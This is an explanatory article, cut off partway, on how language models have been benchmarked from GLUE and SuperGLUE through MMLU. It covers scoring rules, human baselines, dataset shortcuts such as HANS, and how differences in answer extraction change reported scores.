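# From fixed benchmarks to open-ended arenas: how language models have been compared since GLUE

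## What a benchmark consists of and how it yields a score

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare systems. The systems here are language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it and can then answer questions, hold a conversation or write software. In the years after 2018, researchers compared them mainly on fixed tests, in which every model answers the same questions and is scored against an answer key, the stored set of correct answers. Since 2023, members of the public have also voted on which model better answers their own questions, and testers increasingly give models whole jobs and inspect the results.

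Suppose a shop sold 340 umbrellas in March and 425 in April. By what percentage did sales rise?

On a fixed test, a few lines of code compare the model's answer with an answer key. This takes almost no time or money, but if the correct answer is listed as "25%", the code will mark "by a quarter" wrong unless the programmer allowed for that wording.

In a vote, a person reads two answers side by side and picks the better one. If both models reach 25% and only one shows its working, they score the same against the answer key, but a voter can still prefer one of them. However, the voter may not know the right answer. If one model had divided by the wrong month's figure and given 20% in a confident, well laid-out paragraph, a hurried voter might have picked it.

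The question can also be part of a larger task. An agent (a language model that works through many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line) is given the shop's sales files and told to prepare the April report. Someone then accepts or rejects the report. The percentage is now one of dozens of things that can go wrong, and the agent may calculate correctly but from the wrong column. The shopkeeper learns what he needs to know from a rejection, but it gives a researcher little information about the cause.

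### The parts of a benchmark

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, divide the classic benchmark into four components: a problem to learn, a standard dataset, a measure of performance and a public leaderboard, a table that ranks models by their scores. A slightly different division is more useful for language models, because their results now depend so much on how the tester runs the test.

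A benchmark's tasks limit what its score can measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, and about two in five took at least some of their material from earlier benchmarks. Bean and colleagues give AIME, a mathematics contest, as an example of how reusing material can limit what a score measures. The contest bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score does not predict how well a model will handle harder arithmetic.

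A benchmark also includes the conditions of the test: the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, and the form its answer must take. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the same review required structured output, such as the data format JSON, and a model can lose marks on these for formatting errors even when its reasoning is sound. Two laboratories can publish different scores for the same model on the same questions if they test it under different conditions.

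A scoring rule then turns each answer into a number. The most common is exact match, which gives a point if the answer agrees with the key and nothing otherwise; 81% of the reviewed benchmarks used it at least in part. Other rules encode a view about which mistakes matter. Sebastian Ruder's 2021 essay *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* has a good case from speech recognition. Researchers there first counted the percentage of words a system transcribed correctly, and later settled on the word error rate:

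(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct transcript

If a speaker said "sales rose by a quarter" and the system wrote "sales rose by quarter today", it got four of the five words right, or 80%. This score ignores the added "today". The word error rate counts both the deletion of "a" and the insertion of "today", which makes two errors against five spoken words, or 40%. That better reflects how much a typist would have to correct.

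A benchmark with several tasks also needs a way to combine their scores. Most designers take the ordinary average. Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, object to this, following John Mashey, who helped create the computer industry's SPEC benchmark for processors. SPEC expresses a machine's speed on each program as a ratio to that of a 1978 computer, the VAX 11/780, and takes the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n ratios. The choice of average can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A scores 95 on one task and 45 on another, while model B scores 69 on both. The ordinary average puts A ahead by 70 to 69, but the geometric mean puts B ahead by 69 to about 65, because it penalises uneven scores. Neither average is wrong, but readers who see only the ranking won't know that someone chose between them.

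Finally, a score needs a reference point. On questions with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a model with 40% has covered only a fifth of the distance from guessing to a perfect score: (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2. Another reference point is the human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions. Experts with plenty of time and paid strangers in a hurry will produce very different baselines, so a model can be "superhuman" against one and mediocre against the other. Only 32% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison to people. Church and Alonso would like to report every score as a ratio to human performance, which would solve the problem of mismatched units but make every score depend on which people were tested.

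### Training, validation and test data

A system that has already seen the answers can score 100% from memory, so machine learning researchers divide their examples into three sets. The system learns from the training data. Its developers use the validation data to choose between versions of the system, and they keep the test data aside until the end to produce the score they report. The validation score can't serve as the reported score because the developers picked the version that did best on those questions, and some of its lead was luck.

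Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, trace the practice to the early 1960s, when two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits by hand. Highleyman offered to mail the 1,800 characters to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. Another researcher, Bledsoe, trained his program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten, probably the first documented split between training and test data. Shared data also let researchers check each other's results. Bledsoe and a colleague had reported 78.4% accuracy for one method, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky ran it on their own characters, its accuracy was 19.6%.

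The Netflix Prize of 2006 to 2009 shows the same precaution at a larger scale. Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations and kept about three million ratings secret. Half of them fed a running leaderboard. The other half decided the winner, so a team that had merely tuned its entry to the leaderboard would gain nothing by it. (Netflix never put the winning system into service, as Orr and Kang note. It consisted of 104 algorithms, and the gain did not justify the engineering.)

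In symbols, the error of a model f on n test questions is

error(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a question, yᵢ its answer in the key, and ℓ the penalty for the difference between the model's answer and the key. Under exact match the penalty is 0 or 1, and the formula is simply the share of wrong answers. What people usually want is the error they should expect on new questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka set out conditions that together justify this step: the test data must be independent of the model, the questions must be independent draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions sometimes suffice. Still, only about one in six of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew questions at random, even in part, so the second condition is often more hope than fact.

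### Shared tasks, ImageNet and SQuAD

For a long time, most language research did without benchmarks. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), Kenneth Church recalls that evaluation "was not a thing" when he was a graduate student in the late 1970s. By then, AI researchers had promised a great deal and delivered little, and funders had noticed. When DARPA, the American military's research agency, returned to speech and language in the mid-1980s, it wanted to avoid being fooled again. Orr and Kang credit the solution to Charles Wayne, a manager there, while Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, give a large part of the credit to Fred Jelinek of IBM.

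Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, describes how such a shared task worked. The organisers published a detailed definition of the task, the scoring software, and training and development data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, held back the evaluation data for periodic public tests. Researchers complained that being tested twice a year was like being in first grade again, but once they had the scoring code on their own machines, they began testing themselves every hour. In July 2026, NIST returned to hidden data with a programme that tests AI models on material they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

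Translation was harder to score, because a sentence has many good translations. White (1994) describes how DARPA's 1992 evaluation dealt with this. Professionals translated English newspaper articles about company mergers into the source languages, the competing systems translated them back, and English speakers took a multiple-choice comprehension test on the results. The organisers soon dropped or drastically changed the 1992 methods. In later translation contests, as Yvette Graham explains, large numbers of people judged translations of fresh documents without knowing which system had produced them. Human judgement of open-ended answers is therefore much older than the voting sites.

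In computer vision, the shared task became a yearly contest on ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images that paid online workers labelled. The contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and used about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label was not among a system's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a neural network, and its lead of about ten percentage points over the runner-up did much to turn the field towards such networks. The 2015 winner was the first to beat the human baseline of about 5%, which came from a trained person. According to the chapter *Datasets* in the textbook *Fairness and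 Machine Learning*, 118 of the 1,000 categories were breeds of dog, so the training presumably helped.

Moritz Hardt reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that the ranking of models on ImageNet held up remarkably well on other image collections, even on one that researchers built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. The accuracies did not carry over, so a model's ImageNet score was a poor guide to how often it would be right on other images.

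The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a large test of reading comprehension, appeared in 2016. Paid workers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answer to each was a stretch of words in the passage. Besides exact match, SQuAD used the F1 score, which gives credit for partial overlap with the reference answer. If the reference answer is "spring 1912" and the model answers "in spring 1912", two-thirds of the model's words are correct and it has found all the words in the reference answer. F1 combines these two fractions into a score of 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. Ruder observes that systems took more than 15 years to pass the human baseline on some classic tests, but only about one year on SQuAD's second version. Yet researchers had already found in 2017 that adding a sentence to the passage could make models trained on SQuAD answer incorrectly,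 which suggests that the models relied on matching words more than their scores implied.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

The early entrants in these contests mostly learned one task from training data the organisers supplied. Language models start with pretraining, in which they learn to predict missing or following words across a vast amount of text. The text needs no labels, and the models pick up grammar and many facts from it.

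There are then two ways to get the model to do a particular task. Fine-tuning continues the training on solved examples of that task, which changes the model. For the umbrella question, a developer would train it on thousands of percentage problems with their answers to produce a version specialised in percentages. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and puts the task into its input. The tester either just asks the question or first shows a few solved problems in the same input (few-shot prompting).

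GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, dates from a time when testers normally fine-tuned a model for each task. The later move to prompting spared them this training but gave them less control. Models are pretrained on huge, barely sorted portions of the internet, so, as Hardt points out, the tester no longer knows what a model was trained on, and a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them, so that each has the same preparation, though this would give up much of the convenience that made prompting attractive.

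### Validity and reliability

Two concepts from psychological testing apply to every kind of benchmark. Validity is whether the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues define it as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability in question. Reliability is whether repeating the test would give about the same score.

The same score can be valid evidence for one claim and worthless for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and assumptions A together support an inference I. Suppose a model gets 78% on 500 problems like the umbrella one. We need no further assumptions to say that it got 78% on those problems. To claim that it would get about 78% on other percentage problems, we need the sampling conditions above. To claim that it is good at mathematics, we have to argue that percentages fairly represent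 algebra and geometry. To trust it with the shop's accounts, we would also need evidence about how it handles messy files and missing receipts. Only 53% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review came with any evidence of validity.

Reliability is easier to quantify. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across all similar questions. When a simple average is used to estimate the second, its standard error is the standard deviation of the marks divided by the square root of the number of questions. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly has a standard error of 4 points, and so a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. Another model's score of 84 could easily be higher by chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Only 16% of the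 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Models also vary from one attempt to the next because they usually choose words with some randomness. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their results on any single table problem were more consistent. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton researchers report that agents often succeed and fail at the same task under identical conditions, and that a harmless rewording of the request can make one fail. They call this a lack of reliability in the agent, which differs from the reliability of a test. An agent that completes each task seven times in ten would be a poor choice to run a shop, but it will score near 70% every time on a long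 enough test.

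## How GLUE and SuperGLUE scored language understanding

Most language software before 2018 did a single task, such as sorting film reviews into good and bad or finding answers in a passage. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) combined nine such tasks in one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation (*GLUE*). They wanted to reward transfer learning, in which a model applies what it has learned from one kind of data to another task. Some of the tasks have hundreds of thousands of training examples and others have a few thousand or fewer, so a model that learns each task from scratch does badly on the small ones. All the tasks came from existing datasets that researchers already considered difficult and interesting.

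| Task | What the model must decide | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | accuracy and F1 |
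| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | two correlations with people's ratings |
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy, on familiar and on new kinds of text |
| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | Does one sentence entail another? | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | Does a sentence still follow when a noun replaces its pronoun? | 634 | accuracy |

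Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, print examples from these datasets. One from CoLA is "John made Bill master of himself", which a model should accept. (The sentences come from books and articles on linguistic theory, which explains a lot about them.)

MNLI consists of sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. In one pair, the premise comes from a speaker from St. Louis who recalls that the Cardinals were mostly a losing team, and the hypothesis is "The St. Louis Cardinals have always won." The correct label is contradiction. The label would be entailment if the hypothesis had to be true given the premise, and neutral if it might be true. Researchers call this natural language inference, and four of GLUE's nine tasks take this form.

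### From nine scores to one

Accuracy is a poor metric when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 70 of 100 sentences are grammatical. A model that approves everything gets 70% without knowing any grammar. The Matthews correlation used for CoLA deals with this:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of sentences the model correctly approves and rejects, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly approves and rejects. A model that approves every sentence scores 0. A model that approves 60 of the 70 good sentences and rejects 20 of the 30 bad ones has an accuracy of 80% but a correlation of (1,200 − 100) / 2,100 = 0.52, which GLUE reports as 52. Two of the systems that Wang and colleagues tried at launch scored 0 on CoLA.

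The organisers published the test questions without the answers, and for four of the tasks the answers had never been public. Teams ran their models on the questions and uploaded the predictions to the GLUE website, which returned a score for each task. The site allowed only two uploads a day, to limit tuning to the hidden answers.

For tasks with two metrics, the site first averaged those. It then took the plain average of the nine task scores and ranked the models by it. Here is how that can work out, with four tasks and invented scores:

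| Task | Model A | Model B | Model B, improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Sentiment | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Inference | 88 | 86 | 86 |
| Pronouns | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| Average | 77.0 | 75.8 | 79.5 |

Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks and ties with it on the fourth, which tests pronouns. B's developers then find a trick for the pronoun task, and B takes a 2.5-point lead in the overall score while still losing on the other three tasks.

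The real GLUE was open to the same effect because of WNLI, a task with 146 test questions and a ninth of the total weight. One WNLI question counted for about as much as 140 MNLI questions. At launch, no model beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that by mid-2019 several teams had found a way to generate extra training data, which raised the best accuracy to 90.4%. This alone added (90.4 − 65.1) / 9 = 2.8 points to the GLUE average. The designers knew that equal weights were arbitrary but had no fair way of choosing others.

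GLUE also has a diagnostic set that does not count towards the average. It consists of 1,100 inference questions, which the designers wrote by editing real sentences and tagged by type of difficulty, such as negation or world knowledge. They used every sentence pair in both directions. Someone who has never seen a hummingbird has also never seen one not flying, but the reverse does not follow. The best model at launch scored 28 on a three-label version of the Matthews correlation, while six language researchers averaged 80 on a sample.

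### The human baseline and its passing

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on GLUE. (The Muppet is BERT, a model Google introduced in October 2018 and one of several named after Sesame Street characters.) They hired crowd workers, people paid to do small tasks online, who had no special expertise. For each task, workers read brief instructions and labelled 20 practice examples. They needed to get at least 65% right to continue, but this was a weak filter because they could look at the answers and then change their own. Five workers then labelled each of the task's 500 randomly chosen test questions (145 for WNLI), and the majority's answer counted.

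Nangia and Bowman estimated human performance on GLUE at 87.1, against 80.5 for BERT. They took the majority answer of five people with very little training, and they call the estimate conservative. On CoLA, for instance, their workers scored 66.4, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study.

BERT beat the workers on three of the nine tasks. Its F1 score was more than 12 points higher on the Quora task, which is surprising because the task is only to judge whether two questions ask the same thing. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs and the workers on 20, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched the labels. BERT had probably learned how the people who labelled the data tended to answer. When the comparison covered only examples on which all five workers agreed, the overall gap between people and BERT grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points.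 This selection presumably favours people somewhat, but it also removes examples where the instructions were unclear.

BERT never reached the human baseline of 87.1, but its successors soon did. On May 24, 2019, the best GLUE score was 83.9. By early July, XLNet had scored 88.4, 1.3 points above the baseline, although it beat the workers on only four of the nine tasks. The WNLI trick alone raised scores by more than twice that margin. In October 2019, Raffel and colleagues reached 90.3 with T5, a model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

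### SuperGLUE

Little more than a year after its release, GLUE was thus approaching saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best models. Its designers had already prepared a successor. They put out an open call for harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and that a computer could score. They tested the candidates on BERT and crowd workers, and dropped any task that people found too difficult or on which BERT came too close to human performance. They dropped PAWS-Wiki, a test of paraphrases, because BERT scored 91.9% and the workers 84%.

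This procedure guaranteed that BERT would score well below people when SuperGLUE was released, but not that a different model would.

SuperGLUE's final set has eight tasks. The table gives the scores of the strongest version of BERT when the benchmark launched, people, and the later DeBERTa ensemble. For tasks with two metrics, it shows the average.

| Task | What the model must do | BERT, 2019 | People | DeBERTa, January 2021 |
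|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 79.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Judge whether a text commits its speaker to a claim | 87.6 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect | 73.8 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark every correct answer to a question about a paragraph | 47.1 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name using a news article | 71.7 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
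| RTE | Judge whether one sentence entails another | 79.0 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Say whether a word has the same sense in two sentences | 69.5 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Say whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 64.3 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 71.5 | 89.8 | 90.3 |

SuperGLUE kept RTE from GLUE, and its WSC task is GLUE's WNLI in a different format. The new tasks included whole paragraphs, while GLUE had used single sentences and sentence pairs. They also had less training data. CB has 250 training examples, COPA has 400, and only ReCoRD has more than 10,000. A person can understand the COPA task from far fewer than 400 examples. In one question, the model reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass.

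The human scores for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD came from earlier studies. For the other tasks, the designers roughly followed the method of *Human vs. Muppet*. They used 100 test questions per task (all 146 for WSC) and were slightly stricter about which workers could take part, requiring each to do at least as well as the median worker during practice.

The 18-point gap closed in about a year and a half, mostly in the first five months. SuperGLUE appeared in May 2019, and in October T5 scored 88.9. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes the Microsoft model that became the first single model to pass the human average, with a score of 89.9 on December 29, 2020. By January 6, 2021, an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, had reached 90.3. DeBERTa had 1.5 billion parameters, less than a seventh as many as T5, so size alone does not explain the improvement.

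### What passing the human score meant

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) points out that DeBERTa did not beat people on every task, despite its higher average. The ensemble was behind on five of the eight. Its lead in the average depended on MultiRC, where it was 9.1 points ahead. On the other seven tasks, people scored about 0.7 points higher on average.

MultiRC is also an odd task for models to beat people on. A question can have several correct answers, and half of the score depends on marking every option for a question correctly, which people managed only 51.9% of the time. When T5 beat people by a wide margin on MultiRC and ReCoRD in 2019, Raffel and colleagues suspected that the metrics favoured machine-like answers. T5 and DeBERTa both still made mistakes on COPA and WSC, where people made none.

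The human baselines also came from small samples, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticises such baselines as unreliable. On BoolQ, people scored 89% on 100 questions, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. Because BoolQ is one of eight tasks in the SuperGLUE average, it alone makes the human average uncertain by nearly 0.8 points, more than the 0.1 points by which the single DeBERTa model passed it.

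Some of the answer keys may also have favoured models over people. In the 2020 talk *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman, who helped design both benchmarks, notes that people often disagree about the questions in popular inference and question-answering datasets, and that some are a matter of opinion. A model trained on thousands of labels is probably better than any individual at predicting the majority answer, which would raise its score without improving its reading.

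In 2021, then, a model's average across eight scores passed a rough estimate of what briefly trained people can do together. This was still a remarkable result, given that BERT had trailed that estimate by 18 points. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* objects that the designers' phrase "general-purpose language understanding" encouraged researchers to treat these tasks as a measure of progress on language as a whole. The model's developers, He and colleagues, were more careful. They wrote that it was by no means at the human level of language understanding, because people can combine old skills to handle a new task with little or no demonstration.

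### Shortcuts in the inference data

A model can also get the right answer for a bad reason. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested this on MNLI and on SNLI, a similar but older dataset. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in both datasets. Given a premise, each worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. If the premise is about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men, a quick way to write a false sentence is to say that she is *not* taking money for them.

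Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The task should be impossible without the premise, and always choosing the most common label gives an accuracy of about 35%. The classifier's accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI. On MNLI, it was 53.9% for kinds of text that appear in the training data and 52.3% for other kinds.

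The workers had left clues to the correct label in their wording. "Nobody", "no" and "never" suggested contradiction. Vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggested entailment, since replacing "dog" with "animal" is an easy way to write something true. Neutral hypotheses often added a reason or purpose, and in SNLI they tended to be longer. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, where the SNLI example of entailment was a sentence about animals outdoors.

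To see how far models that read both the premise and the hypothesis depended on such clues, the researchers divided the test questions into an easy set, which the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and a hard set, which it had got wrong. The best of three models scored 87.6% on the easy MNLI questions and 64.1% on the hard ones. This is a large drop, but 64.1% is still far above chance on questions where the obvious clues point to the wrong answer, so the models must have been using the premise too. There is also no simple way to clean the data. Deleting the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, making it a clue for those labels instead.

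*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports similar clues in inference data written by language models instead of crowd workers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still finds "not" and "nobody" among the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for a different kind of shortcut, which uses both sentences but ignores most of the grammar. They built a test called HANS around three rules of thumb that a model might learn:

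- **Lexical overlap:** if all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, answer "entailment". This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to mean that the doctor paid the actor.
- **Subsequence:** answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. From "The doctor near the actor danced", this wrongly concludes that the actor danced.
- **Constituent:** answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" then wrongly implies that the artist slept.

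For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, then generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They tested a smaller version of BERT that had scored 84% on MNLI. Its accuracy on HANS was 95%, 99% and 98% where the three rules work, but 16%, 4% and 16% where they fail. Random guessing would score 50%. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT answered "entailment" every time.

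The sentences were not too hard for people, since crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well whether or not the right answer was entailment, so they were not applying BERT's rules.

McCoy and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the training data. In MNLI, 2,158 training examples support the overlap rule and only 261 contradict it. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to about 100%, while its MNLI score hardly changed (from 84.1% to 84.4%). Some of the gain came from memorising templates, since BERT sometimes still got every example of a sentence type wrong when that type was left out of the added data. But on short comparisons, which HANS does not contain, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on cases where the overlap rule fails.

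The MNLI score could not have revealed any of this, because the test questions were produced the same way as the training questions and contained the same regularities. Holding back the test data keeps a model from memorising the answers, but the model can still use a shortcut that works equally well in both sets.

### The progress that GLUE made visible

Models had learned more than tricks. GLUE put no restrictions on how a model worked, so researchers could use it to directly compare ways of reusing what a model had learned. The strongest early system that used neither multitask training nor pretraining beyond single words scored 63.7. A system built on ELMo, which learned from text how a word's meaning depends on its context, scored 66.5. GPT then reached 72.8 and BERT about 80. Each score covers the same nine tasks, so these gains are hard to attribute to a lucky choice of dataset.

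The small tasks show the transfer most clearly. On RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, systems at GLUE's launch scored about 56%, little better than chance. BERT scored 70.1%. A variant of BERT trained jointly on all of GLUE's sentence-pair tasks scored 85.1%, and Nangia and Bowman suggest that MNLI's 393,000 examples helped it with RTE. T5 later reached 92.8%, close to the human score of 93.6%. Models trained on MNLI may also have carried its shortcuts over to RTE.

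The diagnostic set is better evidence on that point. Its designers had checked for clues in the hypothesis by running the same kind of classifier, which saw only the hypothesis and scored 32.7% and 36.4%, about chance. Scores rose here too, from 28 at launch to 42 by mid-2019, and by 2020 T5 was within ten points of people on SuperGLUE's simpler two-label version. But the remaining mistakes could be bizarre. One of Bowman's examples of what this set tests is whether eating pizza with some friends implies eating some friends.

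BERT's gains also depended heavily on having many training examples for each task. When Nangia and Bowman gave it at most 500 per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. In his talk, Bowman described the goal as a model that already understands English when it starts learning a new task. He doubted that anyone could soon build another GLUE-style benchmark, and he listed several alternatives, including testing models on new tasks with few or no training examples.

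## How MMLU tested models without training them on the task

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, made it practical to test a model on tasks it had not been trained on. It had 175 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as T5. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on SuperGLUE with few-shot prompting, putting 32 solved examples of each task in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 71.8, compared with 69.0 for a version of BERT fine-tuned on SuperGLUE's 125,000 training examples and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model.

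Fine-tuning was therefore still the better way to get a high score on a known task. GPT-3's scores also varied widely between tasks. It got 92% on COPA, which tests cause and effect, but its 49.4% on WiC, which tests word senses, was no better than chance.

Brown and colleagues had other reasons to avoid fine-tuning. Someone has to label thousands of examples for every new task, which is hard for a task like critiquing a short story. A large model may also learn the quirks of a narrow training set, as BERT did with MNLI. GLUE's procedure had a further drawback for anyone choosing between models, because a GLUE score measures performance after training on the task, while GPT-3 users just type a request.

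### What MMLU asks

Four months later, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presented a benchmark for models used in this way. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Five questions per subject serve as solved examples, 1,540 are for validation, and about 14,000 make up the test, with at least 100 in each subject.

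One high school mathematics question asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. Subtracting 25 from 100 gives 75, but the list includes both ends, so the answer is B. In a law question, a salesman ignores a "No salesmen" sign and is injured by an explosive charge the owner buried in the driveway. The model has to choose whether he can recover damages, and on what grounds.

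The tester's prompt names the subject, shows up to five solved questions, and then gives the new question followed by "Answer:". Testers do not fine-tune the model on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that people learn a subject mostly by reading about it, and that fewer than 5,000 American bar exam questions exist to practise on. They also expected that a test without fine-tuning would avoid the kind of shortcuts that models had learned from MNLI. When they did try extra training on law, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached only 32.8% on the law questions after fine-tuning on about 2,000 additional ones, and 36.1% when it had also been trained on 1.6 million summaries of legal cases. Testing without fine-tuning still required them to assume that models had not already been trained on the questions, which students had collected online.

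Random guessing scores 25%, and crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8% without giving the test to a group of experts. They used the 95th-percentile test-taker's score where they could find it (around 87% for the medical exam) and made an educated guess where they could not. Because the estimate combines 57 subjects, it is closer to the performance of 57 strong candidates, each tested on their own subject, than to that of any one person.

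### From 44% to 90%

Versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored around 25%, the same as guessing. The full model scored 43.9%, about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The best result at launch, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets. So training on similar tests still helped, even when it didn't include MMLU.

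The averages hid oddly uneven results across subjects. GPT-3 got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and it did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). It could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. Its confidence was also a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. When asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it answered 23 with 97.5% confidence, giving the number of pairs instead of the total of 46.

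Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". In 2023, OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, and at the end of that year Google reported 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, just above the expert estimate. By mid-2024, several companies had models at about 88%. Some of MMLU's listed answers are wrong, so these scores were close to the practical maximum.

Google got the 90% by having Gemini Ultra write out its reasoning many times for each question and counting the majority answer if enough of the attempts agreed. It compared this result with GPT-4's score from an ordinary prompt with five solved examples. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) points out that Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% with that kind of prompt, which is below GPT-4.

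### How a program reads the answer

Two testers can mark a model's answers differently even when they use the same questions and the same five examples. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a model gives 40% to "The", 20% to "B", 15% to "A" and 5% each to "C" and "D" after the question about the list of numbers.

The original MMLU program considers only the four answer letters and picks the most likely one, so this model gets a point for B, even though it would not have shown that knowledge to a user. Another program might let the model write its answer and compare the text with the key. The model would then probably begin a sentence with "The" and get no point, because scoring written text also tests whether the model keeps to the format.

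In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of freely downloadable models run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company's staff ran the same models through three programs. The original MMLU program compares the probabilities of the answer letters. The program from HELM, a large collection of tests at Stanford, checked the letter that the model wrote. The leaderboard's program, from the non-profit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the full answers, such as "B. 76".

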